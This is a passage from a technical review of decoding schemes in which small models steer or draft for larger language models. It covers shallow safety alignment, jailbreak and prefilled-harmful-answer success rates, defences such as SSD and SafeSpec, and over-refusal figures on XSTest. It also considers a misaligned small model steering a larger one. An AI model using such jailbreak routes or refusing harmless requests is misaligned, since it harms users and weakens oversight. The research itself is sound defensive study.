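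In the main tests, the value model was as large as the model it steered, so those results are weak evidence about small helpers. A separate set of tests used a 4-billion-parameter value model with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and a 3-billion-parameter one with Llama-3.1-8B. Steering still worked, often best when it was applied to an even smaller share of tokens, but the steered model was at most 3.5 times as large as the value model. Unlike the small model in nudging, a value model returns scores and writes no words.

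A Skywork reward model judged the answers, and the Llama value models also started as Skywork reward models. This could inflate the Llama scores, though the trends were similar when GPT-4o judged some of the same settings.

The study also tested steering only the first tokens. On safety, this worked about as well as the entropy rule when few tokens were steered, but steering more of them soon brought no further improvement. It also made answers to general instructions less helpful. A good opening therefore seems to determine more of a refusal than of an ordinary answer.

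### Why the first words settle so much

The opening matters partly because of how developers train models to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models with and without safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

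The Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained model and its untuned version, measured at every position of a set of harmful answers, was far higher at the first few tokens than later on, so training had mostly changed how the model begins its answers.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to training. Human-written examples rarely begin with harmful text and then turn to a refusal. When developers reward a model for its own answers, it soon learns to begin with a refusal, so it almost never produces a harmful opening and is almost never penalized for how it continues from one.

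Qi and colleagues gave untuned models the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, untuned | Gemma-7B, untuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Starting its answers with five words of a refusal made the untuned Gemma model about as safe as the trained one, which gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests without those opening words. Refusals are a familiar pattern in ordinary text, so a model trained only to predict text can continue one. However, the test counts any answer without harmful content as safe, so some of the continuations may have been poor refusals.

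The same concentration at the start made a few exactly verified tokens so useful in draft-and-verify systems. It also appears outside safety, though less sharply. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the first part of each answer. On one dataset, a model trained on the first 40% judged answers correctly 76.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on full answers. Although the overall scores were close, training on the shortened answers lowered accuracy on chat from 81% to 70% and raised accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 81%.

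In another experiment, a preference-trained 8-billion-parameter model wrote the first tokens, and the same model without preference training wrote the rest. At the same divergence from the model without preference training, these answers earned a higher reward than answers produced by blending the two models at every token. Weak-to-Strong Decoding splits the work the same way, but here the two models were the same size, so the benefit of a well-chosen opening doesn't depend on a size gap.

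Training can change how much a language model depends on the opening of its response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which models received their safety training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response, this suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognizing harmful text become clearer as the text gets longer, though the model may keep writing it. A small model's opening would probably have less influence on models trained to act on these signs throughout an answer.

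### Five percent of the tokens

Suppose every answer is 100 tokens long and a small model writes the first five, which start either to refuse or to comply. If they start to refuse, the large model continues the refusal 98% of the time, about as often as the untuned models did after "I apologize, but I cannot". If they start to comply, the large model switches to a refusal 1% of the time. The table compares a cautious small model with a careless one.

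| Small model | Refusing openings | Answers that refuse | Share of tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 88% | 5% |
| Careless | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Replacing the small model changes the refusal rate by 82 percentage points, although the large model writes 95% of the text in both cases. The change is the product of two differences:

(0.90 − 0.05) × (0.98 − 0.01) = 0.82

When one small model replaces another, the change in refusal rate depends on two factors, how differently the two small models open and how strongly the large model follows an opening. Neither factor depends on the share of tokens the small model writes. If the large model refused equally often after either opening, the second factor would be zero, and replacing the small model would not change the refusal rate.

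Token share can also overstate a model's influence. Under exact verification, a draft model may write most of the text and still have no effect on the distribution of answers. Token share does give some indication of which model supplied the detail. In the example, the large model chooses nearly all the wording and facts, and the small model decides between two possible answers to one question.

Fei and colleagues' tests across model families show how much influence can vary by task. They used three different small models to nudge Gemma-2-27B.

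| Small model | GSM8K, small model alone | GSM8K, nudging | MMLU, small model alone | MMLU, nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

The choice of small model changed the score by less than 3 points on the knowledge questions of MMLU, but by 31 points on mathematics, where the scores followed the same order as the small models' own ability.

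### Did the large model already have the behavior?

These results can also be read as evidence that the small model adds very little. On this view, the large model learned from its original training text how to refuse, explain and reason step by step, and the opening only selects one of these behaviors.

The experiment with refusal openings is the best evidence for this view. The words "I apologize, but I cannot" contain no information about the request, so everything after them came from the untuned model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, got a similar result without supplying an opening. At every step, they added 5 to the untuned Qwen2.5-7B's logits for 50 tokens that safety training makes more likely, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas raising the logits of random tokens gave 35.0%.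 They did not report the effect on harmless requests, which the model might also refuse after such a large increase.

A fixed opening has the same weakness, because it would refuse a request for a recipe as readily as a request for a weapon. A useful system also has to identify which requests to refuse, and in Weak-to-Strong Decoding the small model makes the first judgment. The small model can therefore help determine when to refuse, even if the large model is already able to do so.

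Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, separated these two kinds of knowledge for mathematics. They let an untuned model write the answer and used a reasoning model trained from it to detect when a step such as checking a result was due. When one was, they pushed the untuned model's internal state towards that step. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gain from training while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. It recovered only 11% for four models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use skills they already had, while imitation gave them new skills. The experiment did not use a smaller model to steer a larger one, but it suggests that a few interventions work well only if the large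 model already has the skill.

With Llama 3, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model solved 73.3% of GSM8K problems alone, while the untuned 70-billion-parameter model solved 39.7%. Nudging the large model with the small one gave 68.5%, which is worse than using the small model alone. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's later training, which strengthened mathematics and reasoning as well as format. The 31-point spread in the cross-family test is also evidence against pure selection, because the choice of helper should not matter so much if helpers only chose a format.

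*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much a helper adds. It measures how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task when the program can call a pretrained model. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Reaching the best performance could take megabytes to gigabytes when the model had only been pretrained, but far less once developers had tuned it.

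Their measure counts any extra model weights as part of the program. A fixed refusal opening takes only a few dozen bytes, so its success shows that the untuned model needed little extra information to refuse. A 2-billion-parameter helper takes about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The small model in Nudging writes only a small share of the tokens, but this does not prove that the large model needed little information, because choosing those tokens may draw on everything the small model has learned.

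A small model can control the output even when it only selects among behaviors the large model already has. In the example with 100-token answers, the large model could already both refuse and comply, and the small model determined which it did in most cases. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that someone could nudge a large model with a small one trained to be harmful, but they did not test this.

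## A small safety model that takes more control when the two disagree

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), which Wang, Zhu and Cheng introduced in August 2025, responds to disagreement between the two models, whereas Nudging responds to uncertainty in the large model. A small model with stronger safety training drafts every token, and it gets more weight when its drafts stop matching the output.

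### A safety expert of the target's own size

SSD adapts a formula from *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). They noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, words such as "Sorry" are usually still among the target's most likely next tokens. To push these words back up, they fine-tuned a copy of the target on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. With q for the target and p for this safety expert, each candidate token gets the score

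F(x) = q(x) + α · (p(x) − q(x))

The formula combines probabilities, whereas proxy-tuning adds logits. If α is between 0 and 1, F is a weighted average of the two distributions. SafeDecoding sets α to 3, which gives 3p(x) − 2q(x), so a higher target probability q(x) lowers a token's score. The method steers only the first two tokens, and the target generates the rest on its own.

On Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safeguards, the success rates of six jailbreak methods fell from 40–100% to 0–9%, while time per token rose by 7%. But in 31 of 250 responses, the model refused at first and then complied, and steering only two tokens can't prevent this. The expert is also as large as the target, so it can't speed up decoding by drafting tokens for the target.

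### Why a constant mix was not enough

Wang, Zhu and Cheng replaced the expert with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model. They fine-tuned it to switch to a refusal even after an answer has begun with harmful text, a property known as deep safety alignment.

They first kept α constant, with Llama-2-13B-chat as the target. A large α sharply lowered the GSM8K score, and a small one left the target poorly protected. They concluded that a constant α causes over-refusal and makes the model less helpful, because the two models differ so much in ability. The GSM8K scores are better evidence of lost helpfulness than of over-refusal, since TinyLlama is very weak at mathematics and wrong answers could explain the drop without any refusals.

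### Two candidate sets and a switch

SSD therefore switches between two schemes. In both, TinyLlama drafts three tokens and the target scores them in one pass. At each position, the program picks the candidate with the highest F, where p is now the draft's distribution. It continues through the draft until its pick differs from the drafted token, then outputs its pick and starts a new draft.

The Intersection scheme favors usefulness. The program takes the k most likely tokens from each model and raises k until the two lists share at least ten tokens. These shared tokens become the candidates. If none of the target's top few choices is among them, the program uses the target's top ten instead. For Llama 2 targets, α is 0.3, so the target has 70% of the weight.

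The Union scheme favors safety. Its candidates are the target's top ten tokens and the draft's top ten, so a refusal word in the draft's top ten stays available even if the target ranks it low. This scheme uses an α of 0.8.

The scores below are for Setting B, where only the small model has safety training. The vocabulary has only three tokens, so all of them are candidates under both schemes.

| Scheme | Sorry | Sure | Well |
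|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, α = 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Union, α = 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The program picks "Sure" under Intersection and "Sorry" under Union.

The match ratio determines which scheme applies. It is the share of output tokens that match the draft, measured over consecutive windows of seven tokens. Every answer starts under Intersection with a threshold of 0.6, so at least five of the first seven tokens must match to avoid a switch to Union. If the scheme stays the same after a window, the threshold drops by 0.1. If the scheme changes, the threshold returns to 0.6. (The published pseudocode has the comparison backwards, but the text and the diagram both link a low ratio to Union.)

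Here is an invented run on a harmful request.

| Window | Scheme | Threshold | Tokens matched | Ratio | Next scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intersection | 0.6 | 2 of 7 | 0.29 | Union |
| 2 | Union | 0.6 | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | Intersection |
| 3 | Intersection | 0.6 | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | Intersection |
| 4 | Intersection | 0.5 | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | Intersection |

In window 1 the target starts to comply while the draft keeps proposing a refusal. The draft takes over in window 2 and writes the refusal, which the target then continues.

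The quick return to Intersection is probably typical. At α = 0.8, the target can replace the draft's first choice with another token only if it prefers that token more than four times as strongly as the draft prefers its first choice. Nearly every token therefore matches under Union, whatever the request, so the ratio is informative only under Intersection.

The schedule leaves two gaps. The first check comes after seven tokens, so the answer may already have a harmful opening, and the draft model needs its special training to recover from it. The threshold also reaches zero after six windows (42 tokens) without a switch, so an answer that turned harmful after that point would hardly ever trigger one. Wang, Zhu and Cheng lower the threshold because the models agree more as an answer grows.

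### Results against SafeDecoding

The main safety test used 330 harmful requests, each with the start of a harmful answer already filled in. The table shows GSM8K scores and the share of answers that were harmful when that start was 20 tokens long. The last column is for target models that received the deep safety training themselves. The draft model for Llama-3.1-8B was Llama-3.2-1B.

| Target | Measure, % | Alone | SafeDecoding | SSD | Target trained directly |
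|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | 34.2 | 34.6 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| | GSM8K | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | Harmful answers | 32.4 | 30.6 | 5.5 | not tested |
| | GSM8K | 32.3 | 31.5 | 26.5 | not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | Harmful answers | 68.8 | 68.8 | 10.3 | 26.7 |
| | GSM8K | 24.6 | 15.5 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | 49.8 | not tested | 5.9 | 1.5 |
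| | GSM8K | 81.8 | not tested | 75.2 | 10.3 |

SSD transferred most of the small model's new safety behavior to targets 6 to 12 times its size. It also reduced the targets' mathematical ability much less than training them directly did, especially on Llama-3.1-8B.

The comparison with SafeDecoding is uneven, though, because SafeDecoding steers only two tokens and its expert wasn't trained to recover from a harmful start. On three ordinary jailbreak methods against Vicuna, attacks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time with SafeDecoding, 8% to 18% with SSD, and 58% to 86% with no defense. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect that SSD did worse than SafeDecoding here because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style.

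SSD caused little over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.0% of them on its own, 20.8% with SSD and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. SSD lowered helpfulness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, by 0.04 to 0.14 for the three older target models and by 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B. SafeDecoding lowered them by 0.17 to 0.28 for the older models.

SSD also cut the time per token by 8% on Vicuna, 11% on Llama-2-7B and 29% on Llama-2-13B compared with the undefended models, whereas SafeDecoding added 2% to 7%.

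### Danger or ignorance?

A low match ratio can mean that the request is dangerous, or just that the small model doesn't know the answer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng show that the average ratio was clearly higher on GSM8K than on harmful requests, especially early in the answer. They don't report how often a harmless question fell below the threshold. Results on XSTest can't settle this, because its questions sound alarming but are mostly easy, so a small model can answer them much as a large one would.

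Of the benchmarks tested, GSM8K comes closest to measuring performance on hard, harmless questions. Llama-2-13B lost 5.8 points on it with SSD and only 0.8 with SafeDecoding. False alarms could explain the loss with SSD, but so could the Intersection scheme, which gives TinyLlama 30% of the weight even when there is no alarm.

The Vicuna result is more reassuring. For Vicuna, α is 2 under Union, so the decoding score is 2p(x) − q(x), which penalises whatever the target prefers. Using this score for long stretches would probably wreck a calculation, yet the GSM8K result fell by only 2.2 points. However, the researchers measured GSM8K performance with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap that may not fully reflect a wrong number.

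There is good reason to expect false alarms in principle. Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, relate the acceptance rate under exact verification to how well each model knows the task. Let u be the true distribution of next tokens for a task, and let e_p and e_q be the average total variation distances of the draft and the target from u. Then

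|acceptance rate − (1 − e_p)| ≤ e_q

The acceptance rate is 1 minus the distance between the two models, so the bound follows from the triangle inequality. If the target is off by 0.1 and the draft by 0.5, the rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, even when the task is harmless.

They also measured the effect with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems translated into several languages. Acceptance rates differed by 13% between the fastest and slowest languages. Japanese had both the lowest accuracy and the slowest decoding. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) likewise found that acceptance tends to be lower in languages with less training data. These figures don't apply directly to SSD, because its ratio compares the draft with a mixture of the two models. But SSD could well classify a harmless question in Japanese as riskier than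 the same question in English.

Disagreement also doesn't show which model is the safe one. In Setting A, where the target usually refuses and the draft is misaligned, the program picks "Sorry" under Intersection, by 0.52 to 0.38, but "Sure" under Union, by 0.68 to 0.22. The more the target disagreed with a harmful draft, the sooner SSD would give control to the draft. Wang, Zhu and Cheng assume the small model is trustworthy and didn't test this case.

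### Other ways to decide when the small model should act

One remedy is to compare two small models instead of a small and a large one. In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure how far safety training changed a small model's probabilities for a list of refusal words, then scale the logit adjustment by that change. The tuned and untuned versions are about equally weak at hard physics problems, so that weakness mostly cancels out in the comparison. In Setting B, training raised the probability of "Sorry" from 0.20 to 0.60, which would bring the adjustment close to full strength. On a harmless question, neither version is likely to start with "Sorry", so the adjustment stays near zero.

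SecDecoding changed MMLU scores by less than a point on Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B. But Llama-3-8B's TruthfulQA score fell from 51.9% to 43.2%, so the signal still affected some harmless questions.

Another remedy is to check whether the small model is confident. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo et al., 2026) studied a small security expert that proposes tokens for a larger programming model. The existing rule accepted a token x if q(x)/p(x) exceeded 0.3, where q(x) is the larger model's probability for the token and p(x) is the expert's. When the expert is unsure, p(x) is low, which raises the ratio and makes acceptance more likely. *CoGATE* adds a gate that ignores the expert unless the expert is confident enough. With StarCoder-7B, this raised the score for programs that were both working and secure from 32.8% to 35.2%.

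SSD already has some of this protection, because a draft model that spreads its probability evenly across tokens has little effect on which token a weighted average favors. This doesn't help when the draft model is confidently wrong, and the protection disappears at Vicuna's setting of α = 2.

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a 4-million-parameter supervisor that accepts or rejects each token of a larger model, and found that its judgments were close to chance at most positions. Letting it act only when it was confident and the token carried information skipped about half of its interventions. This made the large model more useful but often less safe. The paper's headline gain of 15.6% on a safety benchmark combines a 36.2% gain in helpfulness with a 5.5% loss in harmlessness. Compared with constant supervision, harmlessness fell in 9 of the 15 combinations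 of model and safety benchmark.

### Putting the safety judgment in the target

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small classifier, called a safety head, to the target model instead of relying on disagreement between the models. The head has about 13 million parameters when the target is Qwen3-32B. It takes the target's internal state as input, which the target already computes when checking the draft.

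1. The draft model writes a whole reasoning step.
2. The safety head scores the step. If the score is at least 0.4, the target also rates the step's quality, and rewrites it if the rating is too low.
3. If the safety score is below 0.4, the program deletes the step and inserts a reminder to check for harm.
4. The draft model writes 20 alternatives, and the program keeps the one that the safety head scores highest.

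The table gives average success rates across seven jailbreak methods, wrong refusals on XSTest, and speed on harmless mathematics and science questions. The draft model had 1.7 billion parameters for Qwen3 and 8 billion for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Defense | Qwen3-32B: jailbreaks / refusals / speed | DeepSeek-70B: jailbreaks / refusals / speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% / 1% / 1.00 | 51% / 3% / 1.00 |
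| SafeDecoding | 32% / 20% / 0.82 | 9% / 16% / 0.78 |
| SecDecoding | 22% / 42% / 0.61 | 53% / 3% / 0.57 |
| SafeSpec | 7% / 10% / 2.06 | 7% / 12% / 1.76 |

SafeSpec's advertised 15% reduction in jailbreak success on Qwen3-32B is a drop of 15 percentage points relative to SecDecoding. Compared with no defense, the reduction is 58 points. SecDecoding's slow times may come from running it without drafting. On a 72-billion-parameter target model, its developers measured 0.68 times normal speed without drafting and 1.51 times with it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did not compare SafeSpec with SSD.

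SafeSpec reports false alarms, which SSD does not. Its safety mode switched on 0.04 times per prompt across GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 3.81 times per prompt on jailbreaks. On GPQA, the small draft model alone scored 22% and Qwen3-32B scored 58%, so the two must have disagreed often. A safety head can evidently stay off when the draft model only lacks knowledge. SafeSpec scored 52% on GPQA, but the same drafting method without the safety head scored 53%, so the safety mode accounts for little of the drop from 58%.

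The system has more trouble with harmless questions that sound dangerous. On XSTest, the safety mode switched on an average of 0.32 times per prompt. When the researchers made the system refuse every time this happened, it refused 73% of these harmless questions. These figures are inconsistent, because an average of 0.32 means the mode switched on for at most 32% of prompts. Rewriting the step instead of refusing kept wrong refusals down to 10%.

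The choice of draft model also affected SafeSpec less than SSD's design would suggest for a system where the small model writes most of the text. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter draft with a 4-billion-parameter one changed the jailbreak success rate from 7% to 5% and wrong refusals from 10% to 11%. Both drafts were ordinary Qwen3 models. A draft trained to produce harmful text might leave the safety head with no safe option among its 20 alternatives.

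## A draft allowed to overrule the target on reasoning tasks

SafeSpec's safety head rejects drafted text that it scores as harmful. Other systems put a trained judge in the same position to look for mistakes, and some of their developers claim that a large model becomes more accurate when a weaker one can overrule it. SpecSteer's small model improved the writing because it had the user's history, but in the systems below, the small model has no information that the large one lacks, so any gain needs another explanation.

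### Correct tokens that exact matching rejects

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) showed in *Judge Decoding* that the standard rule rejects a lot of good text, since a good writer often chooses a different word from the target's. When GPT-4o wrote the answers, Llama-3.1-405B under greedy decoding accepted an average of only about two tokens before its first rejection. It also rejected many tokens in human-written Wikipedia summaries.

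Their alternative relies on how the target reacts to a mistake. When they forced Llama-3.1-405B to begin with "The capital of France is Berlin", it went on to correct itself, which suggested that its internal state after a wrong token already contains a sign of the error. They trained a small linear classifier, the judge, to detect this sign, using 500 questions that each had a correct and a wrong answer. They marked by hand where each mistake began. Training on these roughly 30,000 tokens took less than an hour and a half. During decoding, the program keeps a drafted token if either the judge or the standard rule accepts it.

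With Llama-3.1-8B as the draft, the average accepted run grew from 6.3 tokens to 19.7. In optimised software, the system ran 3.9 times as fast as the target alone, compared with 1.8 times for standard speculative decoding. The headline speedup of 9.7 times comes from slower software, in which the standard method already reached 5.3. Accuracy stayed close to the target's on general knowledge, mathematics and coding. But when the researchers removed the coding examples from the judge's training data, the score on HumanEval fell from 86.6% to 80.4%, compared with 71.3% for the draft alone.

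Judge Decoding therefore aims to match the target rather than beat it. *JuDi* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also raises some doubt about what such judges learn. It examined AutoJudge, a later method that labels tokens automatically by replacing one and checking whether the final answer changes. The labels were noisy, and only 25.4% of tokens were consistently critical across four trials. The trained judge's scores also rose with the divergence between the draft and target models' distributions. A training-free rule that relaxes verification where this divergence is small did about as well as AutoJudge. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the rule more than doubled the length of the accepted run of draft tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by about one point.

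A judge that mainly measures how much the models disagree can avoid risky tokens, but its measurement doesn't show which model is right. Making the large model more accurate requires finding the cases where the small one is better.

### The gain formula

Collaborative Speculative Decoding (CoSpec), which *Beyond the Target* introduced in May 2026, tries to find those cases. Suppose the two models disagree about the next token. Let u_D be the chance that the final answer is correct if the system continues from the draft's token, and u_T the chance if it continues from the target's. A perfect arbiter would always take the better branch. Compared with always taking the target's, it gains

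average over disagreements of max(0, u_D − u_T)

Disagreements where the target's branch is better add nothing, because the perfect arbiter stays with the target there. Here are four invented disagreements.

| Disagreement | Draft's branch, u_D | Target's branch, u_T | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
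| Average | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.125 |

The draft is worse on average, but a perfect arbiter would raise the success rate from the target's 0.60 to 0.725. An arbiter whose only error was to choose the draft in the second case would score 0.55, which is worse than the target alone.

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any pair of candidates, even if the second is the target's own second choice. A positive gain therefore doesn't prove that the small model has information the large one lacks.

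### The arbiter and its training

The arbiter starts as a copy of the draft model, with 8 billion parameters for the Llama pair and 4 billion for the Qwen pair, and gains a small set of trainable weights. In each round, the draft proposes 25 tokens and the target predicts its own token at each position. The arbiter takes the prompt, the text so far and both sets of tokens as input. Where the models agree, the program keeps the token automatically. Where they disagree, the program keeps the draft's token if the arbiter's score is above 0.6. At the first rejection, it takes the target's token and starts a new round.

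Training has two stages, both on mathematics problems. In the supervised stage, a separate 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scores the two candidates at each disagreement, and the arbiter learns to predict which one scores higher. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The system writes 12 complete answers to each problem, and the training program rewards or penalises the arbiter's decisions according to whether the final answer is correct.

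When the answer is correct, the reward for the decisions in each round increases with how far the round continues past the first disagreement. If the models first disagree at position 6 and the round ends at position 16, the reward is (16 − 6)/(26 − 6), or 0.5. If the round falls back to the target at the first disagreement, the reward is 0.

In a wrong answer, accepting and rejecting a drafted token both carry a penalty. The penalty for accepting a token is −log q(x), where q(x) is the target's probability for it. This is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The penalty for rejecting a token is always 0.25, because otherwise falling back to the target would go unpenalized even when the target was also wrong. The training program then compares the 12 answers and makes the decisions from the better ones more likely.

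### What CoSpec achieved

The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding. MBPP is a set of short Python problems.

| Target and draft | Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70B and 8B | Target alone | 95.6 | 85.4 | 89.2 | 1.00 |
| | CoSpec | 96.6 | 87.2 | 91.4 | 3.96 |
| Qwen3, 32B and 4B | Target alone | 86.0 | 89.6 | 75.9 | 1.00 |
| | CoSpec | 88.2 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 2.05 |

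CoSpec scored higher than the target on every test, including when sampling at a temperature of 1. Its speed is less remarkable, because EAGLE-3, an exact method with a specially trained drafting module, averaged speedups of 3.79 and 1.92 without changing the target's scores. CoSpec's speed advantage also shrinks on a busy server, to 1.2 times the target's speed with 64 simultaneous requests.

For the Llama pair, CoSpec solved 13 more of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K than the target alone, 3 more of the 164 in HumanEval and 11 more of the 499 in MBPP. The draft alone had solved 20, 6 and 21 problems that the target missed, so CoSpec's net gain was between half and two thirds of the gain from always choosing the better of the two models' full answers. The same arbiter, trained only on mathematics, also raised accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions from 87.5% to 89.2%, and on MATH-500 from 64.8%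 to 66.2%.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers had CoSpec finish the answer twice at each disagreement, once from the draft's token and once from the target's, and checked both answers.

| Which branch was correct | Share of disagreements | Arbiter chose the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Only the draft's | 10.5% | 78% |
| Only the target's | 18.0% | 20% |
| Both | 41.5% | 82% |
| Neither | 30.0% | 62% |

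If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the possible gain under the formula is 0.105 per disagreement. The arbiter gained 0.105 × 0.78 − 0.180 × 0.20, or about 0.046. *Beyond the Target* reports that the arbiter's choice was at least as good as the alternative 94.1% of the time, but this counts every tie as a success, and always choosing the target would have scored 89.5%. Where the choice mattered, the arbiter was right 79% of the time, compared with 63% for always choosing the target.

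An arbiter can also make the system less accurate than the target. On GSM8K, lowering the acceptance threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 reduced the Llama system's accuracy to 93.2%, compared with the target's 95.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 gave 97.1%.

The ablations on HumanEval with Qwen3 suggest that reinforcement learning and its penalty for tokens the target finds improbable matter most. After the supervised stage alone, the system scored 86.9%, below the target's 89.6%. Reinforcement learning without any judge labels gave 91.1%, so the 30-billion-parameter judge contributed little of the gain. Removing the penalty lowered the score to 89.9%, close to the target's. The other ablations changed the score by at most about two problems. Several scores, including the full system's 92.14%, don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 164, which is odd for a single greedy run.

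### A reward model that chooses the steps

Reward-guided speculative decoding, from Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, works on whole reasoning steps. The draft writes a step, and a process reward model, which is trained to rate partial solutions, scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.7, the program keeps the step. Otherwise the target writes a new one. For a step y, the output is

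P(output is y) = w(y) · p(y) + D · q(y)

where w(y) is 1 for steps that pass and 0 for the rest, and D is the chance of a rejection. This is the general output formula with the target as the replacement distribution. The target's probabilities play no part in the test, so the target has no veto over a drafted step. On MATH500, the draft solved 48% of the problems without the target writing anything when a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafted for a 7-billion-parameter one.

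The next table is for Qwen2.5-Math models, with a 7B draft, a 72B target and a 7B reward model.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 85.6 | 42.4 | 71.8 |
| Exact speculative decoding | 84.8 | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| Draft alone, majority vote of 64 answers | 88.0 | 35.9 | 69.8 |
| Draft alone, best of 64 by reward | 86.2 | 36.4 | 68.5 |
| Reward-guided | 88.0 | 42.9 | 72.7 |

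The reward-guided system needed nearly 4.4 times less arithmetic than the target alone on MATH500 and scored higher. But its average gain was 0.9 points, and exact speculative decoding, which should have matched the target, fell short by almost as large a margin, 0.7 points. The draft alone also reached 88.0% on MATH500 by voting over 64 answers. Voting did much worse on GPQA, so extra computation for the draft can't replace the target everywhere.

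The method also failed outside mathematics and science. On AlpacaEval, with a reward model for general conversation, a 1B draft combined with an 8B target won 18.9% of comparisons, while the target alone won 24.5%. Liao and colleagues had not tuned the threshold carefully for this test.

*Arbitrage* (2025) criticises the fixed threshold because it uses the target whenever a drafted step scores badly, even if the target is unlikely to do better. *Arbitrage* instead switches to the target only when the target's expected advantage is positive. CoSpec's arbiter makes a similar choice for single tokens.

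*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* gives the target some say in the score. The small model writes n versions of each step, and each version's adjusted score is

reward + (1/20) · log(q(y)/p(y))

If a step has a reward of 0.80 but is 1,000 times less likely under the target than under the draft, its score drops by 0.35 to 0.45. The program selects a version at random, strongly favoring high adjusted scores, and accepts it if its adjusted score is at least 0.5. Otherwise the target writes n versions, and the program selects one by reward alone.

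The researchers also gave the large model the same reward model and the same number of samples. In the table, the Qwen2.5-Math models have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models have 1.7 and 14 billion. The averages cover five tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, MATH500 | Average | Qwen3, MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1 version per step | 80.0 | 58.2 | 82.4 | 67.5 |
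| Small model, 16 versions | 79.7 | 57.8 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| Reward-guided, 16 versions | 80.0 | 58.7 | 78.5 | 60.9 |
| Guided speculative inference, 16 versions | 82.2 | 60.0 | 84.3 | 66.9 |
| Large model, 16 versions | 83.6 | 62.1 | 85.3 | 69.4 |

Guided speculative inference beat the plain large model on MATH500 with both model pairs. When the large model also had 16 versions to choose from, it scored higher than the method, and its average stayed higher at every sample size from 1 to 256. The small model therefore contributed speed, cutting waiting time by up to 28% compared with the large model using the same number of versions. The method did score higher on some individual tests, such as OlympiadBench with 4 versions, where it scored 39.7% and the large model 38.1%. But the small model alone scored 39.6% there, so the large model had no advantage over it on that test.

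### Knowledge, training or computation?

A combined system can outperform its target because the draft has information the target lacks, because the arbiter was trained on correct answers, or because the system uses more computation per answer. Distinguishing these causes requires different experiments.

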